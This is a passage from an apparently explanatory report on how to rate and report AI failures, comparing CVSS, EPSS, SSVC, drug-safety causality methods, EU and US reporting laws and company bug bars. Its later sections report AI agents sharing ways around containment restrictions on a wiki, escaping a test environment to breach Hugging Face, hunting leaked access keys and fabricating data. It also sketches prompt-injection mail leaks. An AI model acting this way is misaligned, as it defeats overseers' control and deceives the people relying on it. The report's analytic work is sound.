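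Some assessors also decide on a score first and then choose values that produce it. One participant in Wunder's study thought a flaw deserved a Low score and entered "Physical" as the attack vector to get it. A triager who finds 0.0 unacceptable for the self-harm reply could do the same by claiming a low loss of integrity, which would produce 5.3. The score would reflect only the triager's opinion and would mislead anyone who later compared it with other scores. Extensions of CVSS for AI, such as AIVSS from the security non-profit OWASP, add metrics, which also gives assessors more values to disagree about.

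### Severity and risk

The best-known criticism of CVSS is "Time to Change the CVSS?" (2021), by Spring and colleagues. According to Wunder and colleagues, it criticises CVSS for leaving out context and consequences for human life, for example when a vulnerability affects a medical device. In earlier work, Spring and colleagues argued that companies misuse the base score as a measure of risk and that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

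The objection to the formula is that its weights treat ranked categories as measurements. "High", "Low" and "None" give the order of losses but not the size of the gaps between them. The formula nevertheless counts a high loss as about two and a half times a low one (0.56 against 0.22), then adds the result to a score for ease of attack. A different set of reasonable weights could put some vulnerabilities in a different order.

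NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a 2022 draft from the US standards agency, partly defends the CVSS formula. It compared the formula's scores with those of the nearest scoring systems that fully match the recorded opinions of the CVSS maintainers. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, so the formula represents the maintainers' judgement quite accurately. The comparison does not test whether that judgement matches the damage that vulnerabilities cause.

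FIRST answers the charge of misuse by saying that a base score measures severity, not risk. It expects organisations to add their own information about threats and the systems they run, and to weigh factors outside CVSS, before deciding what to fix. Version 4.0 encourages this by labelling scores that use only base metrics "CVSS-B" and scores that also include threat and environmental metrics "CVSS-BTE".

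The reply is correct as a definition, but many organisations do not use CVSS that way. In Wunder's survey, 59% of participants used CVSS to set priorities, while only 55% used either of the optional scores at work. People tend to sort by a single number from 0 to 10, regardless of the manual's instructions.

The CERT Coordination Center, which helped develop SSVC, responds by removing the numerical score. Its *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* uses decision tables to convert the same six groups of metrics directly into a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical. The labels match those of the official calculator. This prevents people from treating 7.5 and 7.6 as meaningfully different, but the self-harm reply would still be rated "None".

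### EPSS and the missing record of outcomes

EPSS, which FIRST also runs, gives every vulnerability it covers a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days. Developers train the model on past vulnerabilities. Its inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age, words in the description, online mentions and published attack code. Data on which vulnerabilities were exploited comes from sensors and decoy systems that detect real attacks.

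On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% probability of being exploited within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, so a low percentage can still rank high. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) converts the 30-day probability p to a one-year probability with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), which gives about 60% for EchoLeak. This assumes the 30-day probability stays constant, which is doubtful here because the flaw was on Microsoft's own servers and Microsoft has issued a fix.

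The predictive accuracy of EPSS is disputed. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, checked 1,226 vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as exploited. Before they were listed, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 0.5, and 22.4% had no score. This is a serious weakness for a team that waits for a high score before acting, but it does not prove that the probabilities are wrong. If EPSS gives 100 vulnerabilities a 10% chance each and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecasts were accurate, yet a study of only those ten would show ten misses.

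Model failures seem to have no equivalent of even this imperfect forecast. EPSS works because each vulnerability has a common identifier, sensors on many networks can detect the same attack, and EPSS's developers know which vulnerabilities attackers did not exploit. Failures of model behaviour lack all three. OpenAI's policy excludes them from CVE numbering, as described earlier. No network sensor can detect a wrong drug dose in a private conversation, and the company rarely learns whether anyone took it.

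Public databases of AI incidents mainly contain harm that reached the news. Training a forecasting model also requires data on the many failures that hurt nobody, so that the model can distinguish them from the dangerous ones. No public record appears to include both. A large developer could start a private one by following up on a random sample of closed reports and recording the outcomes, but it would take time to collect enough serious cases. For now, the only flaws in AI products that EPSS can score are conventional vulnerabilities with a CVE number, such as EchoLeak.

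### SSVC: from questions to an action

SSVC, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, produces a recommendation instead of a score. Different organisations use different trees. The one below is CISA's, for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. An analyst answers four questions:

1. Exploitation: has anyone used the vulnerability in an attack ("active"), is there a public method ("public proof of concept"), or neither ("none")?
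2. Automatable: can an attacker automate the steps up to and including the break-in?
3. Technical impact: does the attacker gain total control of the component or all of its information, or only part?
4. Mission and well-being: how essential is the system to the organisation, and how badly could people be hurt?

The fourth answer is low only if both parts are minimal. It is high if the system is essential or the harm to people is irreversible, and medium otherwise.

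The tree ends in one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the normal update schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" requires supervisors' attention and a faster fix. "Act" requires senior leaders' attention and a fix as soon as possible.

Suppose the researcher who found the mail leak has told only the company. Exploitation is "none", because no attack is known and the method is not public. The attack is automatable, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and nobody has to click. If the attacker can obtain everything in the mailbox, the technical impact is total. CISA gave the same three answers for EchoLeak.

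The last question decides the outcome. A small firm that uses the assistant for convenience, where a leak would do people limited harm, would answer medium and get "Track". A hospital that depends on the assistant to handle patients' messages would answer high and get "Attend", which would become "Act" if attackers began to use the flaw.

Unlike a CVSS base score, this result depends partly on who uses the product. It also comes with a short list of reasons that a colleague can check. The answers still require judgement. For example, the change log *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then changed it to total within days.

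The tree above suits a deployer deciding how quickly to install a fix or restrict a feature. The developer of the assistant has to create the fix, so it would use SSVC's separate tree for suppliers, which includes the effect on customers. A developer serving both the small firm and the hospital would be wise to plan for the effect on the hospital.

SSVC handles the self-harm reply only slightly better than CVSS. Its fourth question lets an analyst record irreversible harm to a person. But the first three concern an attack, and with no exploitation, no automation and no more than partial technical impact, CISA's tree still ends in "Track". A company could keep the decision-tree format and replace the questions about attackers with others, such as whether a person is in danger now and whether the failure can recur.

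### When the methods disagree

Koscinski and colleagues applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a research tool that predicts exploitation from written descriptions. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four.

The systems also differed widely in how many vulnerabilities they rated as urgent. When the researchers divided each scale into bands, the three highest occupied bands contained more than half of the vulnerabilities under CVSS but only four of them under EPSS. Ties made CVSS even less useful, because so many vulnerabilities had the same score as the twentieth that its top-20 list grew to 198.

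Hellsten and colleagues found a similar split in 659 vulnerability records for a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. SSVC labeled 621 of the records "Track" and only two "Act". The 113 records with complete scores in two versions of CVSS averaged 7.55 (High) in v3, yet at least three-quarters of them were "Track" under SSVC. The researchers used fixed rules to derive most of the SSVC answers from existing data, so human analysts might have reached different results.

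CVSS rates severity and EPSS rates likelihood, so some disagreement between their scores is expected, and low agreement is not evidence that either is faulty. It is a bigger concern when two assessors give the same flaw different CVSS scores, because they are supposed to be measuring the same thing.

Combining the methods into one number can hide the assumption that matters most. Hellsten and colleagues propose, but have not validated, a priority score equal to CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS), where "Track" counts as 2 and "Attend" as 8. With NVD's score for EchoLeak, the small firm would get 7.5 × 0.2 × 1.072 = 1.6 and the hospital 7.5 × 0.8 × 1.072 = 6.4. The fourfold difference comes entirely from the numbers chosen for the two labels. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging scores and recommend interpreting them according to what the organisation runs. Multiplying is also a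 problem for a mixed queue of AI reports, because the self-harm reply has a CVSS score of zero and its combined score would stay at zero whatever the other methods gave.

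## Judging seriousness, cause and reporting deadlines

Drug companies often receive short, alarming messages that nobody can confirm on the day, such as one from a relative saying that someone took a medicine and fell ill. The company may have to tell a regulator before it knows whether the medicine caused the illness. Staff consider whether the outcome was serious, whether the effect was already known and whether the drug could have caused it. These questions apply even when there is no attacker, so the method can also be tried on the self-harm reply and the dosage error, which CVSS does not cover.

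### Serious and severe

FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) is the US edition of a guideline written for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. An adverse event is anything medically harmful that happens to a patient after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The event is serious if it:

- results in death;
- is life-threatening;
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
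- results in persistent or significant disability or incapacity;
- is a birth defect.

Staff should usually also treat an event as serious if it puts the patient in danger or requires treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. The guideline's examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay.

"Severe" describes intensity. A severe headache that passes after a day in bed is non-serious because it leads to none of the outcomes on the list. A mild allergic rash is serious if doctors admit the patient overnight to watch for complications. The distinction makes sorting easier, since two people who disagree about how bad a rash was can still agree that the patient spent the night in hospital.

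"Life-threatening" also has a narrow meaning. It covers events that put the patient at risk of dying at the time, not events that might have killed someone if they had been more severe. This matters for AI companies because many user reports describe harm that could have happened but didn't.

### Expectedness and the two deadlines

A reaction is expected if the product's safety information already describes it. That information is the label for a drug on sale or, for a drug still in trials, the Investigator's Brochure, which summarizes known risks for the doctors running the trial. During a trial, the seriousness and expectedness of a suspected reaction determine how quickly the company must report it.

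| Suspected reaction | Already described | Not yet described |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal or life-threatening | No rapid report | 7 days, with a fuller report within 8 more |
| Serious in another way | No rapid report | 15 days |
| Non-serious | No rapid report | No rapid report |

A separate guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2006) covers drugs already on sale, for which the usual reporting deadline is 15 days. These drugs are the closer parallel to a chatbot with millions of users.

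Companies have an incentive to call a reaction expected, and the FDA guideline limits when they can. An expected reaction is one that has been observed before, not merely one that is predictable from how the drug works. A reaction that is more specific or more severe than the document describes is unexpected. If the document lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and often fatal form, still requires a rapid report. A clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction may also require one.

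An AI model's closest equivalent to a drug label is its system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and known limits. Under the drug rules, wrong doses in one language would not count as an expected failure just because language models are known to invent things or because the system card says the model can make mistakes. Without such rules, a developer could make almost any failure "expected" by publishing a long list of limitations. The DEF CON panel did something similar when it resolved the report about OLMo's legal advice by changing the documentation.

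The comparison is imperfect because a labelled product's composition stays the same, while a model may change every few weeks. A failure described for one version may be much more common in the next. Companies would therefore need to record expectedness by version and use.

### Causality assessment

Drug companies do not have to prove that a drug caused a reaction before reporting it. Under the FDA guideline, a reaction is a suspected drug reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, meaning that nobody can rule it out. According to the guideline, assessors used many different terms for degrees of causality and had no international standard.

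One widely used set of terms is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which collects drug safety reports from around the world. It has six categories:

- Certain: the timing fits, the patient improved after stopping the drug, and no disease or other drug can explain the event. The event is also a recognised effect of such a drug, or it returned when the patient took the drug again.
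- Probable: the timing fits, the patient improved after stopping, and another cause is unlikely.
- Possible: the timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- Conditional: assessors need more data and can expect to get it.
- Unassessable: the information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it.

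AI companies would find the last two categories especially useful. If staff can still retrieve the transcript of the self-harm conversation, the case is conditional. If the company has deleted it and the parent has no copy, the case may be unassessable. Many ticketing systems would close both as "could not reproduce", even though staff could still investigate the first.

*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo et al., 1981) introduced the Naranjo scale, which replaces overall judgement with ten scored questions. The table gives the four most important questions and a possible counterpart for each in an AI investigation. An unknown answer scores 0.

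| Question about the drug | Points | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event come after the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | Did the failure begin after the update? |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped? | Yes +1, no 0 | Does it disappear on the old version, or with the feature off? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does it return when testers restore the new version? |
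| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no +2 | Could the prompt, a retrieved document or the deployer's instructions explain it? |

The other six questions cover earlier reports of the same reaction, the response to a placebo, the amount of the drug in the body, the effect of changing the dose, the patient's past reactions to similar drugs, and objective evidence of the event. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the event, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

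### Rerunning a conversation

Stopping and restarting is much easier with a model than with a drug. Doctors rarely give a patient a second dose of something that may have caused serious harm, but a tester can switch between two versions of a model hundreds of times without risk to anyone. The tester loads the saved conversation up to the user's last message before the bad reply, generates many replies from each version and counts the failures.

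Even a few hundred reruns may be too few to compare two versions. Suppose the old version fails once in 200 replies and the new one once in 50, so the update has made the failure four times as common. With 200 runs of each, a tester would expect about one failure from the old version and four from the new, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Long conversations are harder to rerun. If the tester keeps the model's earlier replies from the original conversation, the rerun tests only the final reply, although the conversation may have gone wrong long before. If the new version writes all its own replies, the user's recorded messages soon stop making sense, because the user was answering something else. The tester could use another model to play the user, but the result would then depend on how well that model imitates, for example, a distressed teenager.

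Some conditions may also be impossible to restore. The developer may have retired the old version, the assistant may have drawn on its memory of past conversations, or a website it read may have changed. If the failure disappears in these cases, the update may not be the reason.

The most important difference is that AI cases often involve two causal questions. A drug acts on the body directly, whereas a chatbot produces words and a person then decides what to do. Rerunning the conversation can show that the model tends to encourage self-harm, but not that the reply led this child to self-harm. To answer that second question, investigators must again rely on timing, other possible causes and the accounts of people who were there, because restarting the child's use of the chatbot as a test would be unethical.

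### How far assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 suspected drug reactions. Two physicians and four pharmacists first sorted the cases using only definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. When the same people later used the scale's scored questions, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86.

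This is a large improvement, but the scale's creators ran the test on a small group of assessors who had seen the cases before. The test also measured only agreement. Six people who follow the same rules can all reach the same wrong answer, and for most individual reactions nobody knows the right one. Later researchers kept proposing alternatives. Agbabiaka, Savović and Ernst (2008), in *Methods for Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions*, counted 34 methods, none of them universally accepted.

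The result suggests that AI companies should ask assessors specific questions instead of asking only whether the model was "probably" responsible. They should not copy the Naranjo points, since nobody chose those weights for language models. Companies could test their questions by giving several assessors the same 50 old reports and comparing their answers.

### The self-harm reply and the dosage error

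The self-harm reply is serious if the child died, was in danger of dying or went to hospital. If the child showed the message to a parent and was unhurt, the event meets none of the listed criteria. The triager could still reasonably treat it as serious if the child needed urgent care to prevent an injury. The triager therefore needs to know what happened to the child before studying the model.

The reply is probably unexpected. Even if the system card warned that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, encouraging self-harm would be more specific and severe than what the card described.

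Suppose the child was injured soon after reading the reply (+2), improved after the parent took the chatbot away (+1) and has a hospital record of the injury (+1). The child was also being bullied at school, which could explain the injury without the chatbot (−1). With 0 for everything else, the Naranjo total is 3, or "possible". If the assessor finds no other plausible cause, the −1 becomes +2 and the total is 6, or "probable". The classification therefore depends on the assessor's judgement about a child they have probably never met. The improvement is weak evidence, because the parent presumably did more than remove the chatbot.

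The dosage error gives the opposite result. Staff can fairly easily establish what the model does by asking it the same questions in several languages and having a pharmacist check the answers. They also need to rule out other explanations, such as a brand name that refers to different medicines in different countries. Errors concentrated in one language would still count as unexpected despite a general warning to check medical advice. Seriousness is harder to establish, since nobody is known to have taken a wrong dose. A dose that could have killed someone does not meet the definition of life-threatening if nobody took it.

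Strictly applied, the drug rules would therefore require no rapid report for nine dangerous answers. The FDA guideline partly makes up for this by telling companies to use judgement about other urgent information, including significant hazards to patients. An AI company needs a similar exception. It should also contact all nine users, because a single hospital admission would make the case serious. (Whether nine reports in one language are more than chance is a question about patterns, which a later section covers.)

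### When the clock starts

In drug safety, the reporting deadline starts to run before anyone has confirmed the report. It starts once the company has an identifiable patient, a suspect product, an identifiable source and an event that appears serious and unexpected. Cases from clinical trials also require a reasonable suspicion that the drug was the cause, but a spontaneous report about a marketed drug usually implies one. A parent could supply all of this in one sentence by writing that a named chatbot encouraged self-harm and that her child is now in hospital. Under the same rule, the company would have 15 days to report the case, even if it had no transcript and had failed to reproduce the reply.

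Recent AI rules use similar logic. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary EU code that developers of the most capable models can sign to show how they meet the AI Act. Signatories must report certain harms if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model directly or indirectly led to the harm. This requires somewhat more evidence than "cannot be ruled out", but far less than proof.

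Suppose the parent's message arrives on 1 March with screenshots, and the company has signed the code. If the company becomes aware of its model's involvement that day, its first report is due by 16 March, or by 11 March if the child has died. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later, and the company can record that it does not yet have some of the information.

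The code's glossary does not define "aware", so if the message sits unread in a support queue for a week, lawyers could argue about whether the reporting period has started. The safer course is to count from the day the message arrived and to give support staff a short list of outcomes, such as death and hospital admission, that they must escalate the same day.

Under OpenAI's governance framework, the incident plan covers more kinds of event than the law requires the company to report, and staff then separately analyse which events meet the legal criteria. The framework sets no time limit for that analysis. Under the code, the analysis has to begin during the technical investigation, because waiting for a root cause could use up the entire reporting period.

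### The AI reporting rules

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table covers the EU rules and the two state laws.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Addressee |
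|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incident | 15 days | Market surveillance authority |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
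| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
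| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

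The deadlines are maximums. For example, *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to report immediately after it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer may lose time if a business customer is slow to pass on a complaint.

Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation, before informing the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who want to change a faulty model should therefore keep a copy of the version that failed, its settings and its logs. The tester also needs that copy to rerun the conversation.

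### What applies now

Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain sensitive areas listed in the Act or as safety components of regulated products. A general chatbot does not automatically qualify. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report (2026), providers' and deployers' obligations for these systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes made by the amending law without naming Article 73. The delay very probably applies to that article too, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems.

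The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission was still accepting comments on a draft until 7 November. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The law firm Hunton reports that the draft's examples of a malfunction include significant drops in accuracy. The coding decline could therefore count as a malfunction, but a malfunction is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

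The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, which are listed in the table. Signatories must also send updates on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving them. The code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had new powers to oversee developers since August 2026.

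California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original obligations were not specific enough, and the amendments brought the act closer to California's. But New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state office only has to review those from developers.

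Both state laws set a very high threshold. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended act, which recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
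- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

California uses essentially the same list. The death of one child after a conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident in either state. A lawyer could call the chatbot's reply a loss of control, a term New York's act does not define, but that would stretch the usual meaning. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to events that already qualify. The EU code would require a report of the same death within ten days. A global company therefore needs to check each serious report against each law.

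### Events that fit no category

The legal triggers for reporting mostly depend on harm that has already happened. Under the EU code, the dosage error would become reportable if a wrong dose seriously harmed someone, but nine wrong answers alone would not start a deadline. The researcher's demonstration of the mail leak is not a breach if no attacker has used it, and the system prompt leak has no documented victim. The deleted files might qualify as serious harm to property, depending on what the users lost. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Signatories include data on near misses when they report a related incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

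OpenAI's German wiki incident is a much larger example. In May 2026, thousands of the company's AI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions meant to contain them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before outside researchers published the story in September, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

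OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning the models pursued something other than what their developer intended. It also said the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which does set deadlines, but concedes that the incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The episode is hard to call a cybersecurity breach because the wiki was open to everyone and the agents apparently did not have to break in. Serious harm to people, property or the environment is also hard to identify. The code lists loss of control among the major risks that developers must assess, but sets no reporting deadline for it unless one of the listed harms also occurs.

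The American definitions fit no better, and New York's act is not yet in force. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Sharing ways around restrictions could count as deceiving the developer, but a regulator would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk and arose outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Commission did receive a report from OpenAI, according to its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, quoted in the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). This weakens the claim that the gap kept regulators uninformed, but the gap remains, because companies can also report events that no rule covers. Reports under the code go to authorities, not the public, so the owner of an affected website might still hear nothing. OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework, which the next section covers.

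The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was easier to classify. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The agents disregarded their restrictions in similar ways in both cases, and the main legal difference was what they happened to reach.

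Regulators can also request information that no reporting deadline covers. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Companies can answer such questions only if their staff recorded near misses and harmless failures when they came in, including those that no law required them to report.

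## Severity scales used by AI companies

Most user reports trigger no legal deadline, so each company decides for itself how serious they are. Microsoft publishes a bug bar, a table that assigns severity levels to types of flaw. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish less, mainly the rules of their bounty programmes. All four describe attacks in some detail but give triagers much less guidance on harmful answers that involve no attacker.

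### Microsoft's bug bar

Staff at the Microsoft Security Response Center use the bug bar as a guideline when they triage reports from outside the company. Microsoft has four severity levels (Low, Moderate, Important and Critical), and staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to take part. An attack is Critical if it can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click on something, the same theft is Important. Microsoft applies the same two levels to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces an incorrect output.

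As with CVSS, assessors would have to decide whether a victim's request for an inbox summary counts as user interaction in the attack. Microsoft gives clicks as its example of interaction and does not settle cases like this, although the decision determines which of the two highest severity levels applies.

A second group of flaws lets an attacker infer hidden information from a model's answers. Their severity depends on how confidential the information is. Copying a model by querying it is Critical if its design or weights are confidential and Low if they are public. Reconstructing records from confidential training data or recovering another user's confidential inputs is Important. Establishing only that a record was in confidential training data is Moderate.

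In this part of the bar, stealing a model has a higher severity level than stealing a user's messages. Stealing the same messages through a zero-click prompt injection would be Critical, so the level depends on the attack method as well as what was stolen.

Microsoft does not consider the extraction of a system prompt a vulnerability at all.

For harmful content, Microsoft staff decide only whether a report is in or out of scope for investigation. The company lists eleven categories, including self-harm, hate speech, election integrity and help with chemical or biological weapons. Staff consider how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model. None of the categories has a severity level, so an answer full of profanity and an answer that encourages suicide can both be labeled "In Scope". The response center does not accept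 reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other Microsoft channels.

### Earlier versions of the bar

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the first AI supplement to Microsoft's bug bar for conventional software. It describes threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and its current text refers readers to the later classification for severity levels. The research behind it covered deliberate attacks and accidental failures, but the supplement covers only attacks. Later versions mostly kept that limit, which explains why the bar has no category for several of the example reports.

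The 2023 version, announced in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, based severity largely on who was affected. If only the attacker saw the manipulated answer, the flaw was out of scope, and Microsoft suggested reporting it through the product's ordinary feedback channel. Severity was higher if other users saw the answer or if it influenced decisions about them. The 2023 version also had a category for tampering with a model during training, which the current tables lack. The announcement mentioned no content categories.

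In 2023, Microsoft treated prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. It no longer does, although a column heading in its current table still mentions system prompts, probably a leftover from the earlier rule. Anthropic also does not treat system prompt leaks as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own prompts. This approach is reasonable if deployers assume that users will eventually read whatever is in a prompt, but it is less helpful to deployers who have already put a password in one.

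### The six reports on Microsoft's bar

If all six example reports concerned Microsoft products, the current bar would give these results:

- Mail leak: Critical, because the attacker obtains another user's mail and the victim does not have to click on anything.
- Self-harm reply: probably in scope, since self-harm is a listed category, but with no severity level.
- Dosage error: no clear answer. The category for false information requires an intent to deceive, and the assistant was simply wrong.
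- Deleted files: no answer if the agent acted on its own. If a hostile document caused the deletion, the flaw would be Critical or Important.
- Coding decline: no answer, because the bar has no category for a general loss of quality.
- System prompt leak: not a vulnerability.

Because speakers of one language received worse answers, the dosage error might fit under "Fairness", which includes worse service for people because of their demographic characteristics. But that label would not show that the error was dangerous, and it would not provide a severity level.

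Only the mail leak receives a severity level. Microsoft may classify problems outside its tables at its discretion, so staff could still investigate the deleted files urgently, but they would have no published criteria to follow.

The system prompt leak does not meet the bar, but the self-harm reply can at least qualify for investigation. CVSS would rank the leak above the reply.

### OpenAI's safety bounty

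OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts three main kinds of problem: harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. Staff can move reports between this programme and the older security bounty, so it matters less if a researcher chooses the wrong one.

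For attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold gives staff a good chance of seeing the problem themselves, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it on 10,000 users could expect to succeed against about 4,000 of them.

A short test can misjudge whether an attack meets the 50% threshold. In ten attempts, an attack that works 60% of the time will succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of tests, and one that works 40% of the time will succeed at least five times in about 37% of tests. OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum number of attempts.

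Jailbreaks are outside the public programme, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. The announcement's examples of excluded jailbreaks are those that make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The self-harm reply could lead directly to harm but lack such steps, because changing how a model behaves late in a long conversation may require retraining.

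OpenAI accepts or rejects each report submitted to the programme and may pay for those it accepts. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for high-severity problems that are consistently reproducible. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion.

### OpenAI's incident plan and disclosure tracks

According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan contains procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Investigators then look for the root cause and determine the scope and impact. The framework does not list the severity levels or their criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI rates similar incidents consistently.

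The framework defines three risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tiers rate a model's capabilities rather than the severity of incidents, so a model in the lowest tier for every danger could still recommend a fatal drug dose to someone.

In September 2026, after the German wiki incident became public, OpenAI set up a separate process for misalignment. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one case, a model working on a task searched public code repositories for leaked access keys. When it could not find the earnings data it needed, it made the data up (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*).

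Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. They then assign it to one of three tracks:

- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- Minor investigation: OpenAI publishes a report within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: no fixed date. This track is mostly for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal duties can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them.

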